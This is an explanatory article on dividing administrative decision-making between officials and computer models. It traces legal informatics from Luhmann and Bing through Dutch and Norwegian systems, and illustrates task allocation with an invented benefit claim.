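# User control and the division of labour between officials and computer models in administrative decisions

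## Administrative decisions and the computer models that support them

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public authority on the rights or duties of a particular person or firm. Examples include tax assessments, building permits, refused visas and cuts in unemployment benefit. Authorities issue these decisions in large numbers and have used computer programs to help prepare them for decades. Some programs only find the relevant statute, while others calculate an amount, score a risk or draft the whole decision letter. The official, meaning the public employee who uses the program and is responsible for the decision, then has to decide what to do with the result.

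Under the German *Administrative Procedure Act* (2004), an authority makes an administrative decision when it regulates an individual case under public law, with direct legal consequences outside the authority. A figure on an official's screen has no such consequences, however exact it is. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act, reprinted in English in *Comparative Administrative Law* (Uhlmann, 2026), treats the rejection of an application as a decision too, so a program that rejects claims is producing decisions.

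### The steps of a decision

The German Act also sets out most of the steps an official takes. It does not apply to benefit claims, which fall under a separate Social Code, but it is a good general model.

1. The official establishes the facts. The authority must investigate on its own initiative and take account of circumstances that favour the person. It can obtain documents, hear witnesses or visit the place.
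2. The official fits the facts to the terms of the law. Is this payment "income"? Is this shed a "building"?
3. The official applies the rule that attaches a consequence to those terms.
4. If the law leaves a choice between outcomes, the official makes it.
5. The official gives reasons: the main factual and legal grounds and, where there was a choice, the considerations behind it.
6. The authority notifies the person. The decision takes effect only at that moment.

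Before making a decision that affects someone's rights, the authority must normally let that person comment on the facts. The official may have to return to the first step after receiving the comments. This can also happen during the second step, because officials often learn which facts are missing only when they try to apply a legal term. The steps are therefore not always taken in order. The Act relaxes some duties for computer-made decisions. An authority that issues them with "automatic equipment" may omit the hearing, and may also omit the reasons if the individual cases do not require them.

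### Fixed rules, open-textured terms and discretion

Legal provisions differ in how much discretion they give officials. A fixed rule gives one answer once the facts are known. An example is the table in *What is the cost-sharing standard like?*, a page on social assistance from the Dutch municipality of Zoetermeer. The table gives each person's rate as a percentage of the amount that two partners receive together. A person living alone gets 70 per cent, two people in one household get 50 per cent each, and four get 40 per cent each. Only people aged 27 or over are counted.

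An open-textured term, such as "joint household", is a legal term that takes judgment to apply to a case. SVB, the agency that pays the Dutch state pension, explains how it interprets a similar term in *What is regarded as a shared household under the AOW pension scheme?* Two adults share a household if both make significant and regular contributions to it. A pensioner and her brother who split the costs and the chores meet the test, but a student who lives with her grandmother, cleans now and then and pays next to nothing does not. If a grandchild's case falls between these two, an official has to judge what "significant" means. The agency also has fixed rules for some cases. Two people in the same house always count as a shared household if, for instance, they were once married to each other or have a child together, whatever each of them contributes.

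Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances. Laws usually signal it with the word "may", as in a rule that the office may reduce a benefit after a missed appointment. Knowing all the facts does not settle such a case. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian government agencies, explains that the decision-maker also chooses how much weight to give each factor. German law requires officials to use discretion for the purpose for which the authority received the power, and Dutch law forbids decisions whose consequences for the person are out of proportion to their purpose.

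Lawyers disagree about where judgment about a term ends and discretion begins. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counts broad standards such as "fit and proper person" as discretion. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, groups discretion and broad standards together as matters of judgment, distinct from objective criteria. According to *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021), some European legal systems require a law to grant discretion explicitly, while courts elsewhere also find it in the application of vague concepts.

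When designing a computer system, it helps to distinguish applying open-textured terms from exercising discretion. An official applying an open-textured term has to determine whether a condition of the law is met, and the consequence then follows. An official with discretion may know that every condition is met and still have to choose between two lawful outcomes. Earlier cases can help a good deal in determining whether a condition is met, but they help less with discretion because they show what other officials chose, which is not quite what the official needs to know.

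### An assistance claim

In an invented case that contains all three, a woman claims means-tested assistance, a benefit for people whose income is too low to live on. She claims 1,000 a month, the full rate for someone who lives alone and has no other income. The office must work out three things.

It must calculate her income. She has payslips from a part-time job, and fixed rules determine which earnings count and how much the office deducts for them.

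It must decide whether she shares a household with another adult who lives at her address, pays something towards the rent and sometimes eats with her. The answer cannot be calculated from these facts.

The office must also decide whether a claimant's missed appointment justifies a 20 per cent cut in her benefit. The law allows the office to make the cut after considering her circumstances, and she says her child was ill that morning. Real benefit systems have similar sanctions. In Germany, for example, job centres can temporarily reduce payments to claimants who breach a legal duty (IAB, 2026). The cut also affects the rest of the household, who live partly on the same money.

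A cut of 20 per cent would cost the woman 200 a month, but a finding that she shares a household could cost her more. At Zoetermeer's percentages, a rate of 1,000 for a person living alone would fall to about 714 for each person in a household of two, a loss of 286. The calculation is exact, but it depends entirely on a judgment about rent and shared meals. If she does share a household, the office also has to consider the second person when it weighs the cut.

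### Three kinds of computer model

A computer model here means any program that derives a suggested answer from case data. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish five classes of such programs by their consequences for values such as accountability and fair procedure. A broader division into rule-based systems, statistical models and language models is enough to follow most of the debate.

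A rule-based system applies legal rules that people have written out in advance. It takes definite entries, such as amounts, dates and yes-or-no answers. The program checks whether the entries meet each rule's conditions and applies the consequence if they do. The same entries always give the same result. This is close to ideal for the woman's income. The program adds up the earnings that count, subtracts any allowance, and deducts the rest from 1,000. An official can trace each line of the calculation back to a provision.

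When such a system fails, the fault often lies in the rules as written. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California, where the typical causes were wrongly coded rules and distortions of policy in the software. One such mistake affects every case that meets the rule's condition. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm when applied to real data. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave. Large systems are also difficult to check because nobody can keep thousands of intersecting rules in their head. Open-textured terms cause a less obvious problem. The program may ask "Joint household: yes or no?" and calculate from the reply, which reduces the hardest judgment in the case to a yes-or-no answer.

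A statistical model's rules come from past cases. Developers give a training program many old records with their known outcomes, and the program finds the weights that best connect the two. For a new case, the model returns a number, usually a probability or a score. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses in child protection, rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Auditors can read its weights and see which characteristics raise the score. Even experts cannot do this with neural networks and other complex models, so they have to rely on approximate explanations made afterwards.

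Reliance on past data is both the strength and the weakness of these models. Amazon trained a recruitment model on ten years of résumés, and the model marked down applications that referred to women's colleges. The law may also change after the training data were collected. Mitrou and colleagues mention a public body that abandoned a housing benefit pilot because frequent changes in legislation made it impossible to estimate income in advance. In the invented case, a statistical model could estimate how often offices have imposed a cut on claimants with similar records. That estimate would not establish whether this woman's reason is good enough, and a child's illness may not appear in the records at all.

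A language model takes in text, such as the claimant's letter, the case file, the statute and an instruction from the official. Its developers trained it on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, and it composes its answer by making such predictions one after another. Because the training is general, an authority can use the same model to summarise a file, compare a household with published examples or draft the reasons for a decision. The model can also take account of a sentence in the letter about a sick child, which a rule-based system could do only if somebody had already created a field for that information.

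A language model's typical fault is a fluent but false answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this partly to the city using an outside supplier's model without testing it enough on the questions it would face. They also warn that a language model's explanation can be persuasive even when it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. An official who asks the model to justify its proposal may therefore get a well-written explanation that provides no better grounds for accepting the proposal.

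Some systems combine these kinds of model. A language model can extract the figures from the payslips and pass them to a rule-based calculator. Developers can go further and let a language model search databases and carry out a series of actions by itself, which Rystrøm and colleagues call an agentic system. The authority then has to supervise the process while it runs, as well as check the result.

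### Between an information tool and full automation

The kind of model does not determine how much of the decision the computer takes over, since a very simple program can issue decisions entirely by itself and a very capable one may only advise. *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology* (van Noortwijk and De Mulder, 2022) classifies legal applications separately by how complex the processing is and by how much influence the user has on the output.

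The plain information tool, which goes back to 1960, is at one end of the range. It finds statutes and judgments, and the official works out what they mean for the case. Full automation is at the other end. The program issues the decision and no official looks at the case first, which the law often restricts when the decision involves discretion. Decision support lies between the two. Its output concerns the particular case, but it is a proposal and has no legal effect until an official adopts it.

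This middle ground covers many uses, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman and OPC list nearly the same ones. A system can automate part of the fact-finding, for example by matching data from different sources. It can also summarise a file, make a preliminary assessment, show commentary on the law when the official needs it, or recommend a decision. Semi-automation means that the computer carries out some steps and an official carries out the others.

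These uses should not be ranked by how final they look. If a data match credits the woman with wages that belong to somebody with a similar name, every later step is wrong, even though the official still calculates, judges and signs. A wrong recommendation at the end of the process, with its grounds set out, might be easier to catch. OPC also lists among the risks a large volume of inaccurate decisions within a short period, which an early, unnoticed error in the data can cause.

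Mitrou and colleagues call for greater human control when a case involves many pieces of information, some of them unstructured or unknown in advance; when past data do not cover them; when it is unclear which law applies; and when someone has to balance competing interests. The woman's income raises few of these difficulties, but her household involves many such pieces of information, and the cut also requires someone to balance competing interests. A system can still help with these decisions without suggesting an outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends programs that break down the factors to consider, link to relevant guidance and require the official to record reasons.

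The official and the model work through a claim together in an exchange known as a consultation. The model might calculate the claimant's income correctly but also fix the order of the questions, so that the official can only type in replies. Or it might answer only what the official asks. An official who signs a refusal in which every finding came from the model has legally made the decision, but has hardly done so in practice. The office that designs the system therefore has to settle whether the official or the model carries out each step, directs the consultation, and makes the decision.

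## How early legal informatics divided the work

Legal informatics is the study of how computers can store, find and apply law. Writers in the field began to discuss the division of work between officials and machines in the 1950s, when few authorities owned a computer. In November 1958 Lucien Mehl, a French administrative lawyer, presented a paper on automation in the legal world at a symposium of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He thought a machine could help people search for legal sources, develop a legal argument, prepare the decision of an administrator or judge, and check that decisions were consistent with each other. He had two kinds of machine in mind, one to retrieve documents and one to answer questions of law.

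In all these uses a person still makes the decision, but the second machine leaves that person less to do. Suppose an official uses it to check whether the claimant in the invented case shares a household, and it returns "yes". That answer already includes a judgment about the rent and the shared meals, so the official need only agree. "Preparing" a decision can mean making such a judgment or finding the relevant statute.

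### The German dispute over whose decision it was

Guckelberger's *E-Government* traces the first legal studies to the late 1950s, when German authorities began to use mainframe computers for large numbers of similar cases, for example in taxation. Officials no longer worked out every amount themselves, and German lawyers wanted to know whose decision the printed result was.

In 1959, Karl Zeidler split such a decision into a legal part and a technical part. He called the technical part a *Verwaltungsfabrikat*, roughly an "administrative manufacture". In the invented case, the finding that the woman shares a household would belong to the legal part, and the new rate of 714 would belong to the technical part.

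Hans Peter Bull, in a book on administration by machines (second edition 1964), and Niklas Luhmann, in 1966, rejected the split. They treated the decision as a whole and attributed the machine's result to the administration, because the administration had programmed the machine. On this view, the figure of 714 is as much the authority's work as the finding about the household. If a programming mistake makes the figure wrong, the mistake is the authority's.

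Attributing the result to the authority is the better answer for the claimant, who receives one letter and loses the same 286 whichever part contained the error. This view has lasted. Busche (2023), in *Verwaltungsautomation 2.0*, classes automatically issued decisions as administrative acts and finds no fundamental legal objection to them. But it is less useful to the official, because it does not show whether the official or the programmers should have noticed the error. The authority may be answerable for a result that the official who signed the letter could not have checked, and that the programmers never saw because they wrote the rule years before the woman applied.

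### Luhmann on people and machines

*Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Luhmann 1966) grew out of a proposal to find out whether automatic data processing paid for itself. Luhmann, who had been an administrative official before he became known as a sociologist, was less interested in whether the law permitted automation than in how it would change the work. The published study has two chapters on dividing functions and work between legal and automated contributions to a decision, followed by others on errors and on the responsibility of staff.

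In describing this division, he used "lawyer" to mean anyone in the administration whose role includes applying law, with or without a law degree. He pointed out that middle-ranking staff in local government did a great deal of this work. The benefit official in the invented case would count as a lawyer under this definition.

Luhmann compared legal and automatic decisions through what he called conditional programming. A conditional programme has the form "if these facts are present, this decision follows", and both a statute and a computer program can take that form. The rule on the woman's earnings fits it completely, but the rule on missed appointments fits only partly because it leaves the office a choice.

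Luhmann also warned against expecting automation to make administration simpler. Each step becomes simpler, since a computer can carry out only very simple ones, but somebody has to design the more complicated system that connects them. The total difficulty stays about the same because it comes from the administration's surroundings, which the computer does not change. The hard part therefore moves from the official, who decides one case at a time, to the people who plan the system. Luhmann thought lawyers were poorly prepared for planning because they were used to people bringing them problems one by one, after the problems had arisen. To take part, they would have to imagine every possible future case as though it had already happened, and he thought this explained their caution.

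To work out what officials and computers should each do, Luhmann (2020) compares the brain with the computer in *Reform und Beratung*, a posthumous collection that opens with a lecture on automation. The brain has a vast amount of storage and handles many impressions in parallel. A driver on a motorway at night sees lights of different colours and speeds, a few lines and a stretch of lit road, and puts them together without conscious thought. Conscious thought is much slower. Anyone can choose at once between four oranges and five, but it takes longer to choose between a basket of three bananas, five oranges and six apples and a basket of seven bananas, three oranges and two apples. The chooser must either decide that bananas matter most or find out the prices and calculate.

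The computers Luhmann knew had at most a few hundred thousand memory positions and took in data through one or a few channels. But they could add up a column of figures as tall as the Eiffel Tower in less than a second. They were fast at work that people do slowly because it requires conscious thought. This suggests that the official should take in the situation and the machine do the calculation.

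The fruit baskets show a difficulty with that division. A computer can total the prices, but somebody must first decide that price is the right way to compare fruit. An official who has to weigh a sick child against a missed appointment must also first decide how to compare them. The calculation is easy once the office has given the machine a weight for each circumstance, but choosing those weights is most of the decision.

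The part of the comparison that depended on hardware is out of date, because memory is no longer scarce and a language model can take in a whole case file. Luhmann's point about order is less dated. A reader can think through a written statute in any order, but a program for the machines he described needed a fixed sequence of steps. Such a sequence can stop officials from going back for a missing fact when the case requires it.

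Luhmann expected the boundary between the work of people and machines to shift. *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (Rogowski, 2023) quotes his response to the argument that machines can solve problems only by strict logic. He expected someone to answer it one day by teaching a machine to make leaps of logic, and perhaps to judge better than people when such leaps are permissible. He knew of work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology on programs for ill-defined problems. He also wrote that whenever advocates of human decision-makers state their reasons precisely, they create the basis for an equivalent machine program.

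This is a serious objection to any division of work based on a list of things machines cannot do. If someone explains that an official is needed because the claimant's letter may mention an illness, a developer learns that the program must look for illnesses. But the objection concerns only ability. A legislature can have other reasons for giving a choice to an official, such as wanting a particular person to answer for it, and a better program does not remove that reason.

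### Fiedler's theory and the Stockholm seminar

Herbert Fiedler, one of the founders of German legal informatics, worked on the structure of the tasks that authorities wanted to automate. Eberle described Fiedler's approach as an "application-oriented structural theory" of automation in public administration in *Organisation der automatisierten Datenverarbeitung in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (1976). Eberle used it as one of three starting points for his own study, along with Wilhelm Steinmüller's theory of legal informatics and Luhmann's administrative science. Lawyers, computer scientists and organisation experts had until then mostly discussed automation separately. Eberle gave legal informatics the main credit for connecting their fields, but thought that many of its results still needed confirmation.

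Eberle treated automated parts of a process and automated output separately from the ways in which automation makes one decision depend on another. This dependence is easy to overlook when thinking about a single official and a single case. In *From Facts to Decision Data*, Schartum describes how one agency establishes a fact, such as a person's income or whether someone supports a child, and another agency reuses the entry. The reuse is lawful only if the relevant term has the same meaning in both agencies' laws. If the social assistance office records the woman as sharing a household and a pension agency later reuses the entry, she may lose money under a different definition that no official has applied to her.

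Schartum also recounts a seminar that a working group on data processing and law held at Stockholm University on 17 April 1969. Peter Seipel, who founded the university's institute for law and informatics, summarised it in a circular the next day. The subjects included the design of algorithms for applying legal rules. Participants saw an advantage in formulating legal norms as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the result for each. They also warned that authorities might apply norms less dynamically and that officials might have less discretion.

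Whoever draws up a decision table has to fill in every combination of conditions, which exposes gaps that legal prose can hide. But the same completeness leaves no obvious place for a new interpretation or a circumstance that nobody thought of.

Schartum's own example, half a century later, is a rule that applies to anyone who "supports a child". The rule is easy to apply when a child under 18 lives with a parent. It is harder to apply when the child is a 17-year-old who lives in a stepfather's household, has some income, and comes home only once or twice a week. An official working without a computer can leave the question open, look at the rest of the case and then make an overall assessment, but a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" does not allow the answer "do not know".

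The way officials must enter facts can also narrow the law. Suppose a statute's preparatory documents support treating certain disabled 18-year-olds, in rare cases, as if they were under 18. If the program accepts only a yes or no to whether the child is under 18, the official cannot enter the circumstances that would justify the exception. Schartum concludes that requirements for how officials may enter facts are in effect binding decisions. The 1969 worry about discretion therefore applies to the input as well as the result, because an official may be free to reject the program's output but unable to include the relevant fact in the calculation.

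### The Norwegian housing aid

By then, Norway was using computers to do more than assist officials. Since the early 1970s the state-owned Housing Bank had run a computer system for housing aid, a payment to certain households with high housing costs. Jon Bing, a law professor in Oslo and one of the leading figures in Scandinavian legal informatics, used the system as his main example in *The Ombudsman and Computerized Administration* (Bing, 1984), a talk to an international conference of ombudsmen in Stockholm.

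Parliament had decided that the aid should cover a fraction of the difference between a household's real and "reasonable" housing costs. To use invented figures, a household with real costs of 5,000 and reasonable costs of 3,000 would receive 0.6 × (5,000 − 3,000) = 1,200 if the fraction were 60 per cent.

Applicants only had to identify themselves. The system then took these steps:

1. It checked the population register to find out how many people lived at the address and how they were related.
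2. It obtained the household's income from the tax authority's register.
3. It looked up in the social security register which benefits the applicant and the other members received.
4. It found the correct rates in the Housing Bank's own tables and calculated the aid.
5. It printed the decision and posted it. Successful applicants received a postal cheque, and the others received a refusal with the exact reason, which the program could identify.

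The system made more than 100,000 decisions in this way twice a year. Once a household was in the system, it received a new decision every term until it withdrew its application.

No official decided the individual case, but Bing's main point was that people had already made many of the choices that determined the result. Legal language can be ambiguous or vague, and two competent lawyers may draw different conclusions from the same text. A programming language allows only one meaning, so programmers have to choose between the possible readings before the first application arrives. Bing compared this to the interpretation an official makes when deciding a single case, but he considered it a form of rule-making because the programmers' interpretation determines every case.

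A 1976 study by Paul Rynning found that the computer program for housing aid varied the rate between zones within a city, using rules that appeared in none of the legal texts it was supposed to represent. If the zone rule lowered the fraction in the invented example from 60 to 50 per cent, the household would lose 200 a term under a rule it could not have read. Norwegian law required the authority to publish such a rule through a special procedure.

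Bing concluded that deciding to build such a system also delegates some detailed legislative power to the people responsible for the programming. He therefore thought writing the program was at least as critical as the decisions it would later produce, and he objected to leaving the work to people without legal qualifications. In *Law and algorithms in the public domain* (2016), Schartum similarly argues that parts of system development could count as quasi-legislation, and looks for ways to make the process more open.

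The zone rule also shows why checking decisions one at a time is a weak control over such a system. The calculation for a household in one zone would have looked correct, and so would its neighbours' calculations. An ombudsman examining a single complaint would have seen nothing unusual without comparing the program with the published rules.

The system also moved the fact-finding to other authorities. It used the population register to establish who lived at an address, so any error in the register would have carried over into the decision about housing aid. Schartum explains that relying on the register in housing cases is justified because everyone in Norway has a legal duty to report a change of residence. This works well enough for an address. In the invented case, a register could show that another adult lives at the woman's address, but not what the two of them contribute to the household.

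### From producing decisions to assisting officials

The Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) at Oslo University has studied legal decision-making systems since the mid-1970s. Bing later distinguished three generations of computer systems for public administration. For understanding the division of work, the most useful distinction in the Oslo research of the 1980s is between programs that produce decisions and programs that help an official analyse a case.

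In *Alderstrygden i et nøtteskall eller skall, skal ikke* (1988), Herrestad distinguished programs that produced legal decisions from legal expert systems, which were meant to assist a person with the legal analysis. Programs of the first kind already existed, such as the one for housing aid, but Herrestad thought they either represented the law incompletely or covered only simple calculation rules. An expert system could help the official make more accurate entries in the program that did the calculation.

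Herrestad gave an example from the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute that had built a prototype to help tax officials determine a special deduction. Once an official had settled the deduction, it became an input to the program that calculated the tax. This is an early example of semi-automation with a clear boundary between the official's judgment, which one program supports, and the arithmetic, which another program does. In the invented case, the first program could take the official through the evidence about the rent and the shared meals. After the official had decided whether there was a joint household, the second could work out the new rate.

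Herrestad tested how much law such a program could hold by entering the Norwegian rules on the basic old-age pension into Crystal. Crystal was a commercial "expert system shell" for personal computers, a program that can draw conclusions from rules but comes without any. It could only deduce conclusions from what he had entered, whereas Norwegian legal method also allows lawyers to reason by analogy, to read a provision more widely or narrowly than its wording, and to consider whether a result is sensible. The shell could hold only one fixed version of the rules and had no good way of representing ambiguity, doubt or a conflict between legal sources. Because these are the problems people take to a legal expert, Herrestad thought a machine that gave expert legal advice was still a long way off. He did not recommend Crystal for any of the legal uses he considered.

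The law itself was another obstacle. The National Insurance Act and its regulations had more than a thousand sections. Asbjørn Kjønstad, who chaired the committee working on a simpler version, complained that to calculate a rehabilitation benefit under chapter 5, an official had to know the disability pension rules in chapter 8, which required the old-age pension rules in chapter 7, which in turn required the calculation factors in chapter 6. Many important answers appeared only in the agency's internal circulars. Over a quarter of the Norwegian parliament's legislative decisions in those years concerned social insurance, so a correct program could be out of date within a few months.

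Bing (1988), in *Conceptual Text Retrieval*, instead left the interpretation to the user. Search systems of the time matched words, so users had to guess the exact words a statute or judgment contained, and they missed some documents. Bing proposed connecting the search system to a model of how the legal rules fit together, so that a user could start from a legal concept and find the relevant texts. The user was then to have access to the original documents. The model helps the official find the law, but the official reads the law itself, so a mistake in the model does less harm than it would in a program that calculates a benefit.

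Bing also described POLYTEXT, a project that Swedish and Californian researchers began in 1979. The system stored information as separate messages, each with an author and a degree of certainty. It could therefore record that an entry was tentative, which Herrestad found very difficult to do in a commercial shell. One message could comment on another without changing the original. The designers wanted the system to reflect a diversity of views. When a user of the demonstration version asked whether anyone could review an arbitration board's decisions, the system returned the text of the rule. The researchers had tried the system on one small set of arbitration rules when the project ran out of money in the early 1980s.

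German and Norwegian researchers met in Bonn in 1981, at a symposium that Fiedler organised on knowledge-based methods in law. Bing traced his idea to informal discussions there with the American legal scholar Thorne McCarty and with Johannes Hansen. The Oslo centre published Hansen's *Simulation and automation of legal decisions* (1986) in its report series, as well as Sergot's *The representation of law in computer programs* (1991), which surveyed and compared the available methods.

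Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and other colleagues at Imperial College London translated part of the British Nationality Act into a logic program, which derives conclusions from rules and facts. They found it difficult to express exceptions, negative conditions, conditions about what would have happened in other circumstances, and open-textured terms. Writing out a statute in this way can reveal conflicts and ambiguities while legislators can still correct them, but the exercise did not provide a method for deciding what an open-textured term means in a particular case. A program can be designed to leave that decision to the user, who then has to know how to make it.

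### Which early claims could be tested

Experiments could not have settled some of the disagreements. Zeidler and Bull differed on whether a printed tax assessment is an act of the authority or a manufactured product, which is a question of law. An experiment also could not have settled whether a particular official should answer for a discretionary decision.

Other claims could be tested, though the people who made them seldom did so. Comparing the program with the published law was enough to test Bing's claim that programming can create new rules, and Rynning had done this. Testing the Stockholm seminar's fear of less dynamic application would require records from before and after a system was introduced, showing how long decisions took to change after a court changed the meaning of a term. To study discretion, a researcher could compare how much decisions vary between claimants with different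 circumstances. Less variation alone would prove little, because officials may previously have treated similar people differently for no good reason.

Bing wrote of his own work that only controlled, comparative experiments could show whether searching by concept was better than searching by words, and that these had to wait until somebody had built a working method. Herrestad suggested that an expert system could help officials provide more accurate entries. This is the claim that matters most for semi-automation, where the calculation depends on the official's entries, and it needs a similar experiment. Officials with and without the system would decide the same cases, and legal experts would check the results against the law.

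### JURICAS and Tessec

Dutch researchers built systems that could be used to study such questions. At Erasmus University Rotterdam, a group that included Kees van Noortwijk developed JURICAS, a tool for making legal advice systems. By 1991 its developers were reporting on its use for social security decisions. The user of this type of system answers a series of questions, and the system derives advice from the answers. The advice is only a proposal, and the user remains responsible for the decision.

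This rule is clear about the status of the output but less informative about control over the consultation. Whoever writes the advice system decides which questions to include and what answers are possible, so an official can be responsible for advice that depends on a badly chosen question. Two systems may both leave responsibility with the official yet differ widely on van Noortwijk and De Mulder's measure of the user's influence.

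Tessec was more specialised. Researchers at the University of Twente developed it in the 1980s to support decisions under the Dutch General Assistance Act, the law on means-tested assistance. It dealt with questions much like those in the invented case. It did well in studies, but the municipalities it was meant for did not adopt it.

These two results are compatible. A study can show that a system helps people apply the law to a set of cases at a particular time, but a municipality must also pay for the system, connect it to its other records, train its staff, and update the rules whenever the law changes. Kjønstad's figures on Norwegian social insurance indicate how much work updating the rules could involve.

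Similar systems later spread among Dutch municipalities, and question-and-answer systems are still in use in Dutch administration. Their spread shows that authorities found them useful, perhaps because they saved time or made the work more uniform, but it is not evidence that the decisions were correct. Researchers had to examine the case files to find that out, as they did in Dutch studies between 1997 and 1999.

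## Dividing a decision between the official and the model

Timmer and Rietveld (2019) report in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* that Dutch rule-based systems worked best where the rules and the entries were simple. In 2018 they interviewed 15 practitioners and academics, and some of the failures these people described had the same cause as those of the 1990s: nobody had properly analysed what the users needed or how the work was organised. An office can avoid this by following a four-step procedure that starts with the decision and leaves the software until later.

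1. List every task the law requires for this type of decision.
2. Ask what each task needs: calculation, search, contact with the person, interpretation or weighing.
3. Compare how well officials and the model perform that task on the same cases.
4. Assign the task, and write down what the other side contributes to it.

The list has to cover general administrative law as well as the benefit statute. In *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*, Groothuis (2006) studied MR-ABW, a program that about a fifth of Dutch municipalities used for assistance claims. She drew up a checklist from both the General Assistance Act and general administrative law, which includes the duty to give reasons.

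In *Talking About Algorithms*, Geirbo and Røste (2023) describe how NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, made such a list for a benefit paid to people who care for sick children. The team put a "stopping point" into the program for each formal requirement, such as whether the applicant applied in time, whether she has lived in Norway long enough, and whether there is any information from a doctor. Making the list exposed gaps in the rules. They assumed a carer who cuts her working hours, so the developers could not tell how to assess someone who had no job. The developers also found provisions that cancelled each other out. As with the Norwegian housing aid, programmers may end up settling such points, and Geirbo and Røste warn that this can leave no record for anyone to check.

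### Splitting tasks finely enough

One provision can contain several tasks, and a model may support all or only some of them. Under the Dutch Act, a municipality could disregard part of the earnings of a parent with a child under five. MR-ABW fully supported this provision, using the official's answers to a series of questions to work out whether the parent qualified. For sanctions, it produced a draft text imposing the cut but did not help the official consider the claimant's circumstances, which the Act also required. Groothuis calls this incomplete support, and the next section covers the errors it leaves.

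Someone who lists "impose a sanction" as a single task will probably think that a program has completed it by producing a draft text. If the list has separate entries for establishing the breach, weighing the circumstances and wording the decision, they can see what the program has not done.

The comparison in the third step is easiest for calculation and search, where a checker can establish the right answer. For an open-textured term, the office can ask experienced lawyers to decide the same cases, though they may disagree with each other. For weighing, the office may have no score for comparing the official with the model, so it has to assign that task according to who should be accountable for it.

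For the woman in the invented case, the division might look like this.

| Task | What it needs | Who does it | What the other side contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her earnings from the payslips | Search | Model | The official checks unclear payslips and asks for missing ones |
| Work out the deduction, including any allowance for a young child | Calculation | Rule-based system | The official confirms the entries, such as the child's date of birth |
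| Find out how she and the other adult live | Contact with the person | Official | The model lists facts missing from the file |
| Decide whether they share a household | Interpretation | Official | The model finds the legal text and comparable decisions |
| Apply the resulting rate | Calculation | Rule-based system | The official enters the finding on the household |
| Hear her about the missed appointment | Contact with the person | Official | The system shows that the hearing is still outstanding |
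| Decide on the 20 per cent cut | Weighing | Official | The system lists the circumstances to consider |
| Write the reasons | Interpretation and wording | Official, who supplies the grounds | The model drafts the text and the official corrects it |

The program does both calculations, but each depends on something an official has confirmed or decided. If the official changes the finding on the household after hearing from the woman, the rate and the paragraph of reasons about it have to change too. Designers therefore have to plan how the rows affect each other as carefully as the rows themselves.

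### Fitts's list

Assigning tasks by comparing people with machines goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements. People, the report stated, were better than the machines of the day at:

- detecting faint light or sound
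- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
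- doing many different things at once

The assistance table mostly matches this list, with the rule-based system doing the deductive work and the official exercising judgment. But other entries in the list are out of date, because a database now stores more case law than any official remembers and statistical models reason inductively. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Many engineers later used the list without regard to this caveat.

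A more basic criticism is that the list treats work as a fixed set of tasks that a designer can hand to one side or the other. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argue that automation changes the work itself, because people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". An official adding up payslips by hand might notice that one month is missing. Once a program does the sum, checking for missing months becomes a separate task that somebody has to remember to assign.

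De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which functions people end up automating. In their view, it captures the main regularity, that automation makes sense where the machine performs better. They argue that the more detailed methods that followed often apply only to a narrow setting or have been tested only in the laboratory. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) also offers some support for the list. In its experiment, a person and a robot shared a physical task that required both accurate positioning and controlled force. Participants preferred to control the position and leave the force to the robot, as the list would suggest, rather than the reverse. They also found this arrangement more useful and satisfying than working unassisted. However, this physical task is very different from an administrative decision such as whether two people share a household.

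The list is a reasonable first guess for the third step of the procedure, as long as the office then makes the comparison and repeats it when the model or the law changes. To meet Dekker and Woods's objection, the table also needs rows for checking entries, passing on findings and reopening a step.

### Sorting whole cases

Instead of dividing the work within each case, an office can let a program handle some cases from beginning to end and leave the rest to officials. If the program only advises on each case, officials still have as many decisions to make. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), which studies online content moderation, gives this as a reason for letting AI decide part of a large caseload.

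The Dutch licence system JES is an early example from administration. Anyone who wanted to discharge waste water into Dutch surface waters needed a licence from Rijkswaterstaat, the national water authority. Technical experts granted most licences by themselves, largely by following earlier ones, and some were legally wrong. There were too few lawyers to check them all and no money to hire more. Regional offices had also begun to differ in what they allowed.

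In *AI-Tools, Politics and Legal Theory*, Schmidt and van Besouw describe how the lawyers first separated the standard applications from the hard ones by hand, because telling the two apart was not itself a standard task. For a standard application, JES asked the same questions as the application form, determined whether the authority could grant a licence, and produced a text ready to print and sign. Users could still edit the text in a word processor. The lawyers handled the hard cases, which they now had time for. Standard applications also received the same treatment in every region.

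The developers left out exceptions that rarely occurred, since exceptions to exceptions would have made the system unworkable. The lawyers were supposed to recognise such cases during the first sorting. This was a sensible compromise, but it relied on the lawyers to catch every case the program did not cover, and an application involving a rare exception may look ordinary on the form.

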